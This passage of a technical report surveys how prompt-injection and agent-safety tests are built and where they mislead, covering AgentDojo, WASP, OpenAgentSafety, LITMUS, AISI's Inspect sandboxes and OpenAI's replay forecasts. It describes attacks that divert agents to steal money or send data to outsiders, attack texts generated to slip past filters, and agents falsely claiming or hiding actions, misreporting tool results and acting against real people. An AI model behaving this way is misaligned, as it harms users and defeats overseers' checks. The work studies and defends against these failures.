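Debenedetti and colleagues wrote AgentDojo's 74 tools as ordinary program functions. The tools cover four environments: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The state of each environment is a set of objects in the computer's memory, such as an inbox, a calendar or a list of transactions. When the agent sends money, a function adds a transaction to the list, and the next call that reads the list returns it. No bank or mail software runs, but the tools' replies cannot contradict each other the way replies generated by a language model can.

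Each security test pairs a user task with an attacker goal. The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, which gave 629 pairs. In the bank, for example, one user asks the agent to pay a bill in a text file, and one attacker wants the agent to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Placeholders in the data mark where the hostile text goes. Each user task also comes with a correct sequence of tool calls, so testers can put the hostile text where an agent doing the task will read it. As in most such tests, the reach term is therefore close to one.

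After the run, one function inspects the environment to check whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether the attacker achieved their goal. Because these functions are fixed code, hostile text cannot change how they score a run. Debenedetti and colleagues report the attack success rate and the agent's utility both without attacks and under attack. Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.

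A tester can also give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes this as a baseline for what the agent can achieve. When an attack fails, the baseline helps the tester tell whether the agent resisted it or was unable to carry out the goal.

The choice of user tasks and attacks to pair affects the result as much as the tools do. One safeguard in the original study had the model choose the tools it needed before it read any untrusted data, then removed the rest. This reduced attack success to 7.5%. In many of the pairs, the user wants the agent to read something and the attacker wants it to send something, so the agent never has the tool that the attack requires. The safeguard could not work in the 17% of pairs where the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack. For example,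 an assistant that pays bills needs a tool for making bank transfers, so this safeguard cannot stop an attacker from using that tool to steal money.

AgentDojo is still widely used. *StepGuard* (2026) places a guard model in front of AgentDojo's tools and measures both attack success and utility, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) runs 13 models on the benchmark. But the benchmark has grown, to 949 pairs in recent evaluations. The bank, Slack and travel environments still contribute 389 pairs, so the workspace's share has apparently risen from 38% in 2024 to 59%. Averages over all pairs therefore weight the environments differently than they did in 2024 and are comparable only within one version.

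### Errors in the tools and the scoring

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a simple safeguard on four popular benchmarks. Their "Sanitizer" is a language model that rewrites each tool's output to remove suspicious instructions before the agent reads it. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, it reduced attack success from 57.7% to zero, but utility without attacks fell from 83.0% to 74.1%. The perfect security score led them to look for faults in the benchmarks.

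Researchers found two flaws in AgentDojo. In some tasks, the hostile text replaced information that the agent needed. The attack on one bill, for example, overwrote the items and the amount due, so the agent could not pay correctly even if it ignored the attacker. In other tasks, the scoring was too rigid. One task asks the agent to send a summary to a colleague, and the scoring function required the colleague's inbox to contain exactly one new message, so an agent that sent the right summary and a second message failed.

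After the researchers corrected these faults, the utility under attack of GPT-4o without a safeguard rose from 60.9% to 72.2%. This is a gain of 11.3 percentage points, which they report as a relative improvement of more than 18%. Part of the gain may reflect a change of definition, because Debenedetti and colleagues meant to count a task as solved only if the attack had no side effects, and a second message could be one. Overwriting the bill, however, is clearly an error, and it makes attacks look more disruptive than they are.

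Agent Security Bench, another popular benchmark, has a more basic fault. Its tools return the same fixed reply whatever the agent asks, so the scoring can check only which tools the agent called. An agent can get full marks even if it calls a transfer tool before checking the balance. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that some models, such as Llama 70B, called every available tool at every step and got a perfect utility score. Tools like these inflate the utility scores of reckless agents, and the benchmark cannot show whether a safeguard interferes with real work.

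The same benchmark counts any call to one of the attacker's tools as a successful attack. Several of these tools are harmless, and the Sanitizer lets their output through because it contains nothing suspicious. This is why the measured attack success rate with the Sanitizer was still 16.3%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues no longer recommend the benchmark for evaluating security.

### Errors in the attacker model

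Even a testbed that imitates the tools perfectly can produce misleading results if it gives the attacker too much power or too little skill. Agent Security Bench gave the attacker too much power by adding the attacker's tool to the tools the agent selected at each stage, even if the agent had not chosen it. An attacker who can only plant text in an email could not do this. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose freely from the full set, which still included the attacker's tools, attack success fell from 73.6% to 9.25%, so most of the original attacks had succeeded only because the benchmark added the tool.

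More often, the attacker has too little skill, because many benchmarks come with a few fixed attack texts. A safeguard can learn to recognise their wording without recognising attacks in general. Bhagwatkar and colleagues showed this with their own Sanitizer, which stopped all of the existing attacks on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. They then disguised the instruction as harmless background information, and finally let a language model revise the attacks using knowledge of the safeguard. Together, these changes raised the attack success rate to 30%. For PromptArmor, another filter based on a language model, the rate rose from 8% to 75.5%.

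*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of test. It keeps AgentDojo's environments and replaces only the attacker, so the change in the score comes from the attacks. The program starts with known attack texts and counts how often each succeeds. A language model then suggests why some worked better than others and writes a new text, which the program tries on the protected agent. After six rounds, the program keeps the new text with the most successes. The attacker sees only the success counts, not the safeguard or the agent's reasoning, and the same text has to work for several different user requests.

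The table shows attack success against GPT-4o-mini. PIGuard and ProtectAI are small classifiers that remove sentences they classify as injections. DataFilter is a language model trained for the same task, and DRIFT combines such a filter with checks on the agent's plan.

| Safeguard | Fixed attack | Generated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
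| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

The ranking of the defenses changes as well as their rates. A developer who relied on the fixed attack would choose PIGuard, but it lets through more of the generated attacks than ProtectAI or DRIFT. PIGuard looks for sentences that read like instructions, and the generated texts could pass as ordinary content of a bill.

CaMeL and ROPE, a newer safeguard that blocks a call if a sensitive value comes from untrusted content, held up much better. This fits the theory, because rewording an email doesn't change where its contents came from. CaMeL was the most effective safeguard overall, but it reduced utility the most on four of the five models.

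GPT-4o-mini is an old model that is fairly easy to attack, and the increases were smaller on newer ones. Against PIGuard, generated attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8.2% with DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Newer models can also make fixed attacks less useful for testing safeguards. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the fixed attack in only 0.3% of cases without any safeguard, so even a safeguard that does nothing would seem nearly perfect with this model.

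The generated attacks do not give an upper limit on attack success either. In a few cases they did worse than the fixed attack, because the program had to return a text that differed from all of its starting texts. Debenedetti and colleagues had already suggested running a collection of attacks and counting a pair as a success if any of them works. Increasing the number of rounds from 6 to 12 raised the success rate against PIGuard from 28.0% to 30.8%. Ma and colleagues also cite work by Nasr, Carlini and others in which attackers with full knowledge of the safeguard and large resources succeeded more than 90% of the time against many published defenses.

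Ma and colleagues left out AgentDojo's workspace tasks because in 52.9% of cases the agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's. The exclusion helps the program, which learns only from successes, but it makes the average over the remaining tasks less representative of office work.

Attack success also depends on the user's request. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much they leave to outside content. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, generated attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the request specified everything, and in 54.2% when it left the choice of action open, as in "do everything on my to-do list". The second figure is uncertain because it rests on only four user tasks. Most of the tasks fall in between, with the user naming an action, such as paying a bill, and the agent reading the amount or the recipient from a document. A firm whose bookkeeper tells the assistant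 to deal with the mail could face a higher attack success rate than the benchmark's average, even if the benchmark's tools and attacker were perfectly realistic.

### Which way the errors push

The table lists common errors and their likely effects on the measured rates. Few researchers have measured these effects one at a time, so most of the effect directions come from reasoning about how the tools work.

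| Error | Measured attack success | Measured utility | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tools' replies contradict each other | Too high or too low | Too low | Reasoning |
| Permissions, limits and second confirmations are missing | Too high | Too high | Reasoning |
| Tools never time out or return damaged data | Uncertain | Too high | Reasoning |
| Tools report success whatever the agent enters | Too high | Too high | Bhagwatkar and colleagues for utility, otherwise reasoning |
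| Hostile text is in a place that the agent is sure to read or that an outsider could not write to | Too high | Too low under attack | Reasoning |
| Hostile text looks out of place | Too low | Uncertain | Reasoning |
| Hostile text overwrites what the task needs | Uncertain | Too low under attack | Bhagwatkar and colleagues |
| The test counts an attempted call as harm | Too high | No direct effect | Reasoning |
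| The attack texts are fixed | Usually too low | Uncertain | Ma and colleagues |

Contradictory replies are mainly a problem when a language model simulates the tools. Suppose the assistant pays an invoice, and the emulator then lists the same invoice as unpaid. If the assistant pays again, the evaluator records a double payment that the emulator caused. If the assistant stops to ask, it fails a task it would have completed with a real accounting package. A check that compares payments with the firm's records will also raise false alarms if the records keep changing. Developers can reduce such errors by seeding the simulation with production records.

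Missing permissions inflate the attack success rate and can also exaggerate how much a safeguard helps. Suppose that 20 of 100 attacks make the assistant order a fraudulent payment, and that the firm's payment check stops 10 of the 20. In the simulation, the check halves the attack success rate from 20% to 10%. Suppose also that the real bank would have refused eight of the 20 payments because they exceed a limit, and that all eight are among the 10 that the check stops. In real use, the check would then reduce attack success only from 12% to 10%, a drop of two percentage points rather than the 10 measured in the simulation.

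Testers also miss accidents when simulated tools never fail. If a simulated bank always confirms payments immediately, the assistant has no reason to retry a payment and accidentally pay twice, so the tester will underestimate how often a check on repeated payments is needed.

The placement of hostile text can make attacks seem more or less successful than they would be in real use. In AgentDojo's Slack environment, attackers controlled a large part of what the tools returned, and attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time in the original study. Few real attackers control so much of what an agent reads. But a filter can easily spot a block of commands in the middle of an invoice, so a safeguard will seem to miss fewer attacks than it would if the text blended in. AgentDojo reduces this second error by putting the text inside realistic content, such as the body of an email, rather than at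 the end of a tool's reply.

A test that counts attempted calls as harm includes payments that the real bank would have refused. A test can also miss harm by counting an attack as successful only if the agent does everything the attacker wanted. One attack in AgentDojo required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information. In the original study, the agent often did one of the two but never both, so the attack never counted as successful. Under this scoring, the attack would count as a failure even if the agent had sent the user's personal information to a stranger.

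### How small errors accumulate

An agent reacts to each reply from a tool, so one wrong reply can change everything that follows. Total variation distance measures how much simulated replies differ from real ones. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If a real bank refuses a payment 3% of the time, its simulation refuses it 2% of the time, and the two are otherwise the same, the distance is one percentage point.

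Suppose that, after any possible history, the distance between the real and the simulated reply to the agent's next call is at most e. After H steps, the probability of any outcome, such as "the thief gets paid", then differs between simulation and reality by at most

1 − (1 − e)^H

The proof compares two copies of the assistant, one with real tools and one with simulated tools, that make the same random choices as long as they have seen the same replies. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) states the standard fact the proof needs, that the real and simulated replies can be drawn jointly so that they differ with probability equal to the total variation distance between their distributions. The first replies therefore match with probability at least 1 − e. If they match, both copies make the same next call, and the second replies again match with probability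 at least 1 − e. Continuing this way, all H replies match with probability at least (1 − e)^H. When they all match, the two runs end in the same way, so the outcomes differ with probability at most 1 − (1 − e)^H.

With e = 1%, the limit is 26% at H = 30, 17% at H = 18 (the longest chain of calls in AgentDojo's original user tasks) and 5% at H = 5. With e = 5%, the limit at H = 30 is 79%.

Adding up the errors gives H × e, which is nearly the same when both numbers are small. But for e = 5% and H = 30 it gives 150%, and a difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 100%. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) traces a similar excess in the standard result for simulators to the assumption that the simulator can go wrong by the same amount of probability at every step. The total soon exceeds 100% because a run that has already gone wrong is counted again at later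 steps.

The 26% is a worst case, reached only if every wrong reply changes the outcome in the same direction. This would happen if the real bank always accepted the assistant's calls, the imitation wrongly refused 1% of them, and a single refusal made the assistant give up. A 30-step task that always succeeds in reality would then succeed only 74% of the time in the simulation. Most wrong replies do less damage. The assistant may ignore an unusual date format or try again after a refusal, and errors that help the thief in some runs may offset errors that hinder the thief in others. The 26% is also pessimistic because e has to cover the least realistic reply that could occur, even if the assistant hardly ever makes the call that produces it.

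A better proof would not lower the limit much without stronger assumptions about the tools or the agent. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites the 2024 result as showing that the dependence on the number of steps and the size of the error is inherent in bounds of this type. A tester can lower the limit by simulating fewer calls. If real software answers 27 of the 30 calls exactly as it would in use, and a simulated tool with e = 1% answers the other three, the limit falls to 3%.

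Testers rarely know e. For free text, it may be close to 100%, because a language model simulating a supplier will almost never write the same emails as the real one, and the formula then gives no useful limit. Testers could group the replies by what matters for the task, such as whether the bank accepts, refuses or delays a payment, and compare how often each type occurs. But this works only if the agent reacts the same way to all replies in a group, and an agent based on a language model may not. Running the same agent with mock and real tools compares the outcomes directly, so testers don't need to estimate e.

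## Emulation with real software in isolated machines

In an emulated test, the agent calls real software, so testers don't have to guess how often an accounting package would reject a payment. But they must build an isolated machine for the software, fill it with invented data and restore it after each run.

### From machine image to reset

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) maintains Inspect, an open-source framework for evaluating AI models. In August 2025 it released plugins that create isolated environments for agents. AISI reports in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* that it uses the plugins for its own tests and has helped METR, Apollo Research and the US Centre for AI Standards and Innovation adopt them. A developer could use Inspect to test the bill-paying assistant as follows, with technical details taken from *Sandboxing*, a page of AISI's Inspect manual.

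1. Machine image. A short file lists the operating system and programs to install, here a mail server and an accounting package. Inspect builds an image from it, and every test case starts from a copy. A version label can later point to an updated image, so a developer who wants identical copies next year has to specify the image's digest, a fingerprint of its exact contents.
2. Seeded files and accounts. Inspect copies in the files for the test case and then runs a setup script. The script might create the bookkeeper's mailbox, enter 40 suppliers in the accounts and deliver the thief's email.
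3. Network rules. The configuration that Inspect generates gives the machine no network access. If the mail server runs on a separate machine, the developer can define an internal network that connects the two but has no route to the internet.
4. Snapshot. A script records the balance, the list of payments and the supplier records.
5. Agent run. The language model runs outside the isolated machine. When it asks for a command, Inspect sends the command in and returns the output.
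6. Inspection. A scoring script compares the new state with the snapshot, for example to see whether any money went to an account that belongs to no supplier.
7. Reset. The developer discards the machine. Inspect gives each test case its own copy, so payments from one case don't appear in the next.

Mistakes in this setup can change the results. Inspect can repeat a command that times out. Unless the developer has turned repeats off, a payment command may pay the same bill twice, and the scoring script will count the duplicate as the assistant's error. A custom tool may read files as the machine's administrator and return documents that the assistant's own account could not open, which makes the permission rules look weaker than they are. Inspect also keeps only the last part of any output over 10 MB, without raising an error, so a scoring script that prints a very long payment log could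 miss a fraudulent payment near the beginning.

The network rules are easy to get wrong. A developer's custom configuration entirely replaces the generated one, and Docker allows outgoing internet connections by default. Even a correct rule covers only what runs inside the isolated machine, so a web search tool that runs in the main evaluation program still has internet access.

### Containers and virtual machines

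A container is a group of ordinary processes that the operating system confines to their own files, process list and network. It shares the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel may let a process escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on hardware imitated in software. In Proxmox, a system for running virtual machines, this hardware includes a motherboard, network cards and disk controllers. To escape, an agent would have to break through the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machine.

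Inspect supports containers through Docker and Kubernetes, and AISI recommends virtual machines on Proxmox for high-risk evaluations. AISI classifies isolation along three axes: which tools the model may use, how well the host machine is protected, and what the model can reach over the network. The bill-paying test needs strict network rules, but a container is probably enough to protect the host. A container may not be enough for a test of whether an agent will attack its surroundings. AISI warns developers not to rely on a restricted user account inside a container, because a capable model may gain administrator rights there.

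The choice between a container and a virtual machine also affects what testers can measure. A container has no kernel of its own and often runs without the usual system services, so a virtual machine is better for testing whether an agent would switch off a firewall. The choice makes little difference when testing a payment check.

### Starting an attack and finishing it

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tests web-browsing agents on working copies of GitLab, where programmers store and discuss code, and the forum Reddit. Both copies are filled with pages from the real sites. The attacker, like an ordinary user, can post an issue or a comment but cannot change the page layout or create pop-ups. The 21 attacker goals include deleting the user's project and changing the email address on the user's account. Each goal appears with two harmless user requests and two styles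 of attack text, which gives 84 cases. The test sends the agent directly to the page with the hostile text, so it assumes that the agent always reaches that text (a reach term of one).

The researchers scored each run in two ways. A language model read the agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether the attack had diverted the agent from the user's request. A fixed rule then checked the site's final state to determine whether the attacker had achieved their goal. The table gives some of the results.

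| Model | Safeguard | Diverted | Attack completed | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 34.5% | 2.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Instruction hierarchy | 53.6% | 0.0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o | None | 32.1% | 1.2% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o | Warning in the system prompt | 16.7% | 0.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | None | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Warning in the system prompt | 50.0% | 3.6% | 71.4% |
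| o1 | Instruction hierarchy | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |

Instruction hierarchy is safety training that teaches a model to give text from tools less authority than the user's request. Attackers completed no attacks against the agent running GPT-4o-mini with this training, but they diverted it in more than half of the cases. The agent also completed fewer than a third of the users' simple requests. These runs used a different program to connect the model to the browser, so comparing them with the other runs doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

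The warning reduced the number of diverted GPT-4o runs from 27 to 14, but completed attacks fell only from one to zero. A tester who had recorded only completed attacks could not have told whether the safeguard had any effect.

To find out where the attacks failed, the researchers labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand for one of the user requests. In nearly half the runs, its first action after reading the hostile text served the attacker. Later it often clicked on something irrelevant or went back to the user's request.

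### Security through incompetence

Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence": the attack fails because the agent is too weak to finish the harmful task. A simple model shows why this makes safeguards hard to judge. Let h be the share of attacks that divert the agent, c the share of diverted runs in which it is capable of finishing the attacker's task, and m the miss rate of a check on its actions. If these are independent,

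attack success rate = h × c × m

Suppose that h is 50% and the check misses 40% of harmful actions. For a weak agent with c = 4%, the attack success rate is 2% without the check and 0.8% with it. For a stronger agent with c = 60%, the rates are 30% and 12%. The check stops 60% of otherwise successful attacks in both cases. But a developer who tests the weak agent and reports "0.8% with our check" credits the check with protection that comes mostly from the agent's mistakes. When the developer switches to the stronger agent, the rate will rise fifteenfold with the same check.

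In WASP, c was about 4% for GPT-4o without a safeguard (one completed attack in 27 diverted runs) and 19% for o1 (14 in 72), or 27% for o1 with a different prompt layout (13 in 49). The two models used different browser programs, which may explain part of the difference between them.

Better models may also be harder to divert, which would lower h as c rises. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on both. Its 356 tasks run in Docker containers with a real command line, file system and browser, plus locally hosted services for file sharing, code and project management. Language models play colleagues and customers, some of whom try to manipulate the agent. The researchers wrote 80 tasks by hand and had GPT-4o generate variations, so the tasks are less varied than 356 separately written ones would be.

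In one task, a fired employee asks the agent to make a private code repository public, and several models did so. A script checks whether the final state of the files and services is unsafe. GPT-4.1 also reads the whole run and judges whether the agent behaved unsafely, counting failed attempts. Both rates cover only runs in which the agent got far enough to face the risk. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the reported percentages.

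| Model | Faced the risk | Judged unsafe | Unsafe final state | Share of runs judged unsafe that ended in an unsafe state | Unsafe final state, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% | 66% | 33% | 41% | 18% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 53% | 52% | 73% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 60% | 51% | 33% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 49% | 49% | 70% | 30% |

GPT-5 behaved unsafely less often than GPT-4o once it faced the risk, but it left nearly twice as many tasks in an unsafe state. It reached the risky point more often and was more likely to complete what it attempted. Claude Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as its predecessor but did more damage. A safeguard that looked good in 2024 because GPT-4o's attempts failed would have looked much worse a year later.

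Incompetence may not explain the whole change. The scripts cannot detect harm done only through text, such as an abusive message, so some runs with a safe final state did cause harm. GPT-4.1 also makes many mistakes as a judge. In a sample of 100 GPT-4o runs, human reviewers rated 72% unsafe and found that 21% had failed before the agent faced the risk. GPT-4.1 rated 36% unsafe and classed 42% as early failures, partly because it mistook temporary error messages for a failed task. Early failures therefore seem less common than the table suggests, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues treat their rates of unsafe behaviour as lower bounds.

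The benchmark also shows why a test of refusal training should include harmless requests. Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved unsafely in 30% of runs where the user openly wanted something harmful, but in 86% of runs where the user meant well and the easiest solution was unsafe. In a run of the second kind, GPT-4o wrote a secret access key directly into a program's code. Testing only malicious requests would have made the training look more effective than it was.

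Evaluators can tell whether an agent was cautious or incapable by scoring the start and the end of an attack separately, as WASP does, or by counting only runs in which the agent reaches the risky point. The simplest precaution is to repeat the test whenever the model changes.

### Checking the machine as well as the answer

An agent's description of what it did can be wrong. *LITMUS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with actions for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, on a full Ubuntu Linux system. In the 117 basic cases, the attacker is the user, unlike in the bill-paying example, and gives a dangerous order, such as stopping the service that allows remote login or sending a login token to an unknown mailbox. Six further sets, which bring the total to 819 cases, put the same orders behind a pretext, in a document or web page, or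 alongside a malicious "skill", a file of instructions that the agent loads to learn how to do something.

Five copies of GPT-4o run each test. One plays the user. Another inspects the system with commands, for instance to see whether the firewall is active. A third uses this evidence to decide whether the dangerous action took place. A fourth sees only the instruction and the agent's final answer, and decides whether the agent claimed to have carried out the action. The fifth prepares the system before the test and restores it afterwards.

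The agents carried out between 40.6% (with Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 71.5% (with DeepSeek-v3.2) of the basic orders. Most of the models rank highly on a separate test of ordinary tasks, so the lower rates probably reflect refusals more than incompetence. The rates also depend on the program that runs the model. Replacing OpenClaw with another agent program, Hermes, lowered the rate for GPT-5.3-Codex from 58.1% to 34.5% but raised the rate for Qwen3.6-plus from 55.8% to 76.1%.

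In 8% to 10% of the cases on OpenClaw, the agent's answer did not match the state of the machine. In 4.6% to 6.0% of cases, the agent claimed an action that had not taken effect, and in 2.9% to 4.8%, the action had taken effect but the answer did not confirm it. The researchers describe the second group as verbal refusals, but some may not be, because their labelling rule also counts answers that agree to the order without confirming completion.

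Zhang and colleagues conclude that tests which read only the agent's answers overstate its safety, but their results support this only for some kinds of action, not for the totals. For changes to system settings by GPT-5.3-Codex, the attack success rate is 63.4% when judged by the answers and 67.7% when judged by checking the machine. In the totals, the two kinds of mismatch roughly cancel out. The agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a rate of 42.4% by its answers and 40.6% by the machine check, and with DeepSeek-v3.2 both methods give 71.5%.

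Errors by the judging models may explain part of the mismatch. Human reviewers checked 351 cases and found errors in 2.0% of the verdicts based on the machine and 4.0% of those based on the answers. In the worst case, these errors would account for about six percentage points of the eight-to-ten-point mismatch. Checking the machine is still useful in any individual case, because a bookkeeper whose assistant writes "I did not make the payment" needs to know whether the money has left the account.

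The researchers also tested a safeguard consisting of instructions telling the agent to state the effect of each action and whether it is harmful before acting. Attack success fell from 71.5% to 18.2% with DeepSeek-v3.2 and from 40.6% to 10.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. For orders to send data to outsiders, it fell to zero with both models. All of the test cases are harmful, so the tests could not measure a false alarm rate.

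### What emulation still gets wrong

The table lists five remaining sources of abstraction error and their likely effects. The directions of these effects come from reasoning about the bill-paying assistant, because none of the three studies changed these features one at a time.

| Source of error | Measured miss rate | Measured false alarm rate | Measured utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data are sparse and tidy | Usually too low | Too low | Too high |
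| There are no real users or background traffic | Too low for human approval, too high for questions to the user | Too low | Usually too high |
| Outside services are missing | Too high if the safeguard allows what it cannot verify | Too high if it blocks what it cannot verify | Too low if the task needs the service |
| The tester resets the machine after each case | Too low | Too high if the safeguard learns from past approvals | Uncertain |
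| Isolation blocks the channel that an attack would use | Too low if only completed harm counts | Too low, if testers can measure it at all | Too low |

Checking payments is easy when each of 40 invented suppliers has one name and one account number. Real accounts contain duplicate entries, outdated bank details and suppliers with similar names. With such data, the check would hold more genuine payments, a thief could more easily pass for a supplier with a similar name, and the assistant would pick the wrong invoice more often. Measured utility also depends on the tasks the tester chooses. In WASP, GPT-4o completed 82% of the simple requests that the researchers had chosen, even under attack, but only 19% of a more ordinary set of tasks on the same two sites. Evaluators can make the data more realistic by importing public pages, as in WASP, or by copying production records and replacing only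 the names and account numbers. They should keep the duplicates and errors, because these cause the false alarms.

Simulated users can bias a test in either direction. In LITMUS, the model that plays the user answers "Yes, I am sure" when the agent asks for confirmation. This makes a safeguard that asks for confirmation look less useful than it is, because a real user might reconsider. Tests tend to overstate how well human approval works, because a tester with three payments to review is less likely to approve them unread than a bookkeeper with 60. Scripted users also tend to give clear, prompt instructions, which raises utility. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) contrasts OpenAgentSafety's containers with a live deployment on Discord and email, where several people gave instructions and it was unclear who had authority over the agent. To approximate these conditions, evaluators can have the firm's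 staff use the emulated system for a few days. They can also run scripts that deliver ordinary mail and change records while the agent works, so the safeguards have a realistic amount of harmless activity to judge.

Some safeguards depend on services that testers can't install. The payment check might query the bank to confirm that the name on an invoice matches the account. Without a reply, the check may release the payment, which raises its measured miss rate, or hold it, which raises its false alarm rate, so the results don't show how it would perform with a working bank. Many providers offer test versions of their services, and testers can replace others with software they host themselves, as OpenAgentSafety does for file sharing. But a substitute may lack the original's defenses. For example, Reddit's moderators and spam filters might remove some of the hostile posts that stay up on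 WASP's copy. If no substitute is adequate, testers can leave out the affected tasks and report how many there were.

Resets keep the test cases independent, but they also hide harm that develops slowly. Suppose the thief persuades the assistant to save a new account number for a supplier. The scoring script finds no fraudulent payment and scores the safeguards as successful, and then the reset deletes the number. In real use, the firm would pay the thief the following month. Resets also cause too many alarms from a check that learns which suppliers the bookkeeper trusts, because it treats every supplier as new after each one. Before each reset, evaluators can compare the full state of the machine with the snapshot, including supplier records and the agent's saved notes. They can also run several months of invented business on one machine, moving its clock forward, and reset it only at the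 end.

Incomplete resets cause errors too. In LITMUS, the commands that prepare or restore the system failed in 10 of the 351 cases that people checked. If one case leaves the firewall off, a later case that orders the agent to switch it off may count as a successful attack even if the agent refuses.

Isolation can prevent the harm that the tester wants to measure. Every model that LITMUS tested on OpenClaw obeyed orders to send data to outsiders more often than any other kind of order, in 70% to 97% of cases. If a tester cut the network and counted only data that arrived, the measured rate would be zero with or without a safeguard. WASP avoids this by including a server that stands in for the attacker's site, so that a rule can check whether the stolen data reached it. The bill-paying test could likewise include a dummy bank and a mailbox for the thief. A closed network also lowers utility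 when a task needs an outside website or a software download, and it leaves few legitimate outgoing messages on which to test a filter.

Testers can allow connections to a few named addresses and log every other attempt. They still have to remove details that reveal who they are, since AISI found that an agent with restricted network access could identify the institute from domain names and certificates. Any outside connection also needs close monitoring, because agents in one of AISI's cyber evaluations took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

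## Replaying recorded production traffic

Replay tests a new model or safeguard on recorded production traffic, rather than the invented data that emulated tests depend on, and nothing the model or safeguard does takes effect. The firm with the bill-paying assistant could give a new model last month's emails and requests and see which payments it orders, without connecting it to the bank.

### Forecasting a new model's behaviour

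OpenAI has used replay to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Sampling. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message, and call this part the prefix.
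2. Regeneration. The new model writes the next reply.
3. Audit. Software searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Forecast. For each listed kind, a grading model with fixed instructions labels every reply. The share of replies that it labels as misbehaviour is the forecast for the new model.
5. Check. After the release, the researchers run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

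Because the prefixes come from recorded production traffic, they contain few signs of a test. GPT-5.2 classified replayed conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, a period that covered four releases in the GPT-5 series. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concern content such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished work. The sample excludes business accounts and conversations with attached files. A firm that made the same exclusions would leave many invoices out of its sample, because they often arrive as attachments.

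### How accurate the forecasts were

Across 60 pairs of a category and a release, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Because the observed rates run from under 1 to over 300 per 100,000 replies, a method can score well by telling common behaviours from rare ones. The correlation would also stay the same if every forecast were five times too low. The size of the errors is more informative. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, the forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 7.

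A developer deciding whether to release a model may mainly want to know which problems will get worse. Williams and colleagues compared replay with one of OpenAI's usual tests, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covered nine kinds of forbidden content over three releases, and in 13 of these 27 cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts in 7. Three of the prompts' six errors were ties on extremist content, where neither the old nor the new model gave an unsafe answer to them. Without these three cases, replay was right in nine of ten and the prompts in seven.

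In the other 14 cases, where the rate changed less, replay was right in eight and the difficult prompts in nine, which is little better than chance. Before a release, the developer cannot know which changes will be large, so it cannot assume that the 92% applies to a given forecast.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. One was that replay would predict rates more accurately than simply assuming they had not changed since the previous model. The results did not support this (p = 0.66). The table shows rates for five of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

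| Category | Previous model | Replay forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Replay predicted that the new model would misreport its tools about three times as often, something the simple forecast could not do. But replay also predicted that invented facts would fall by half, and they rose. Replay was closer than the simple forecast in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less.

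The scoring rule matters here too. If p is the forecast rate and q the observed one, the score for a category is

loss = −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

and lower is better. This rule gives common behaviours much more weight than rare ones. The forecast for invented facts was 2.5 times too low and the one for extremist content 3.5 times too low, but the error on invented facts adds about 40 times as much to the loss. Without that category, replay would have beaten the simple forecast on average. Without the category on tool results, it would have lost by much more. A test that one category can reverse does not settle which method is better.

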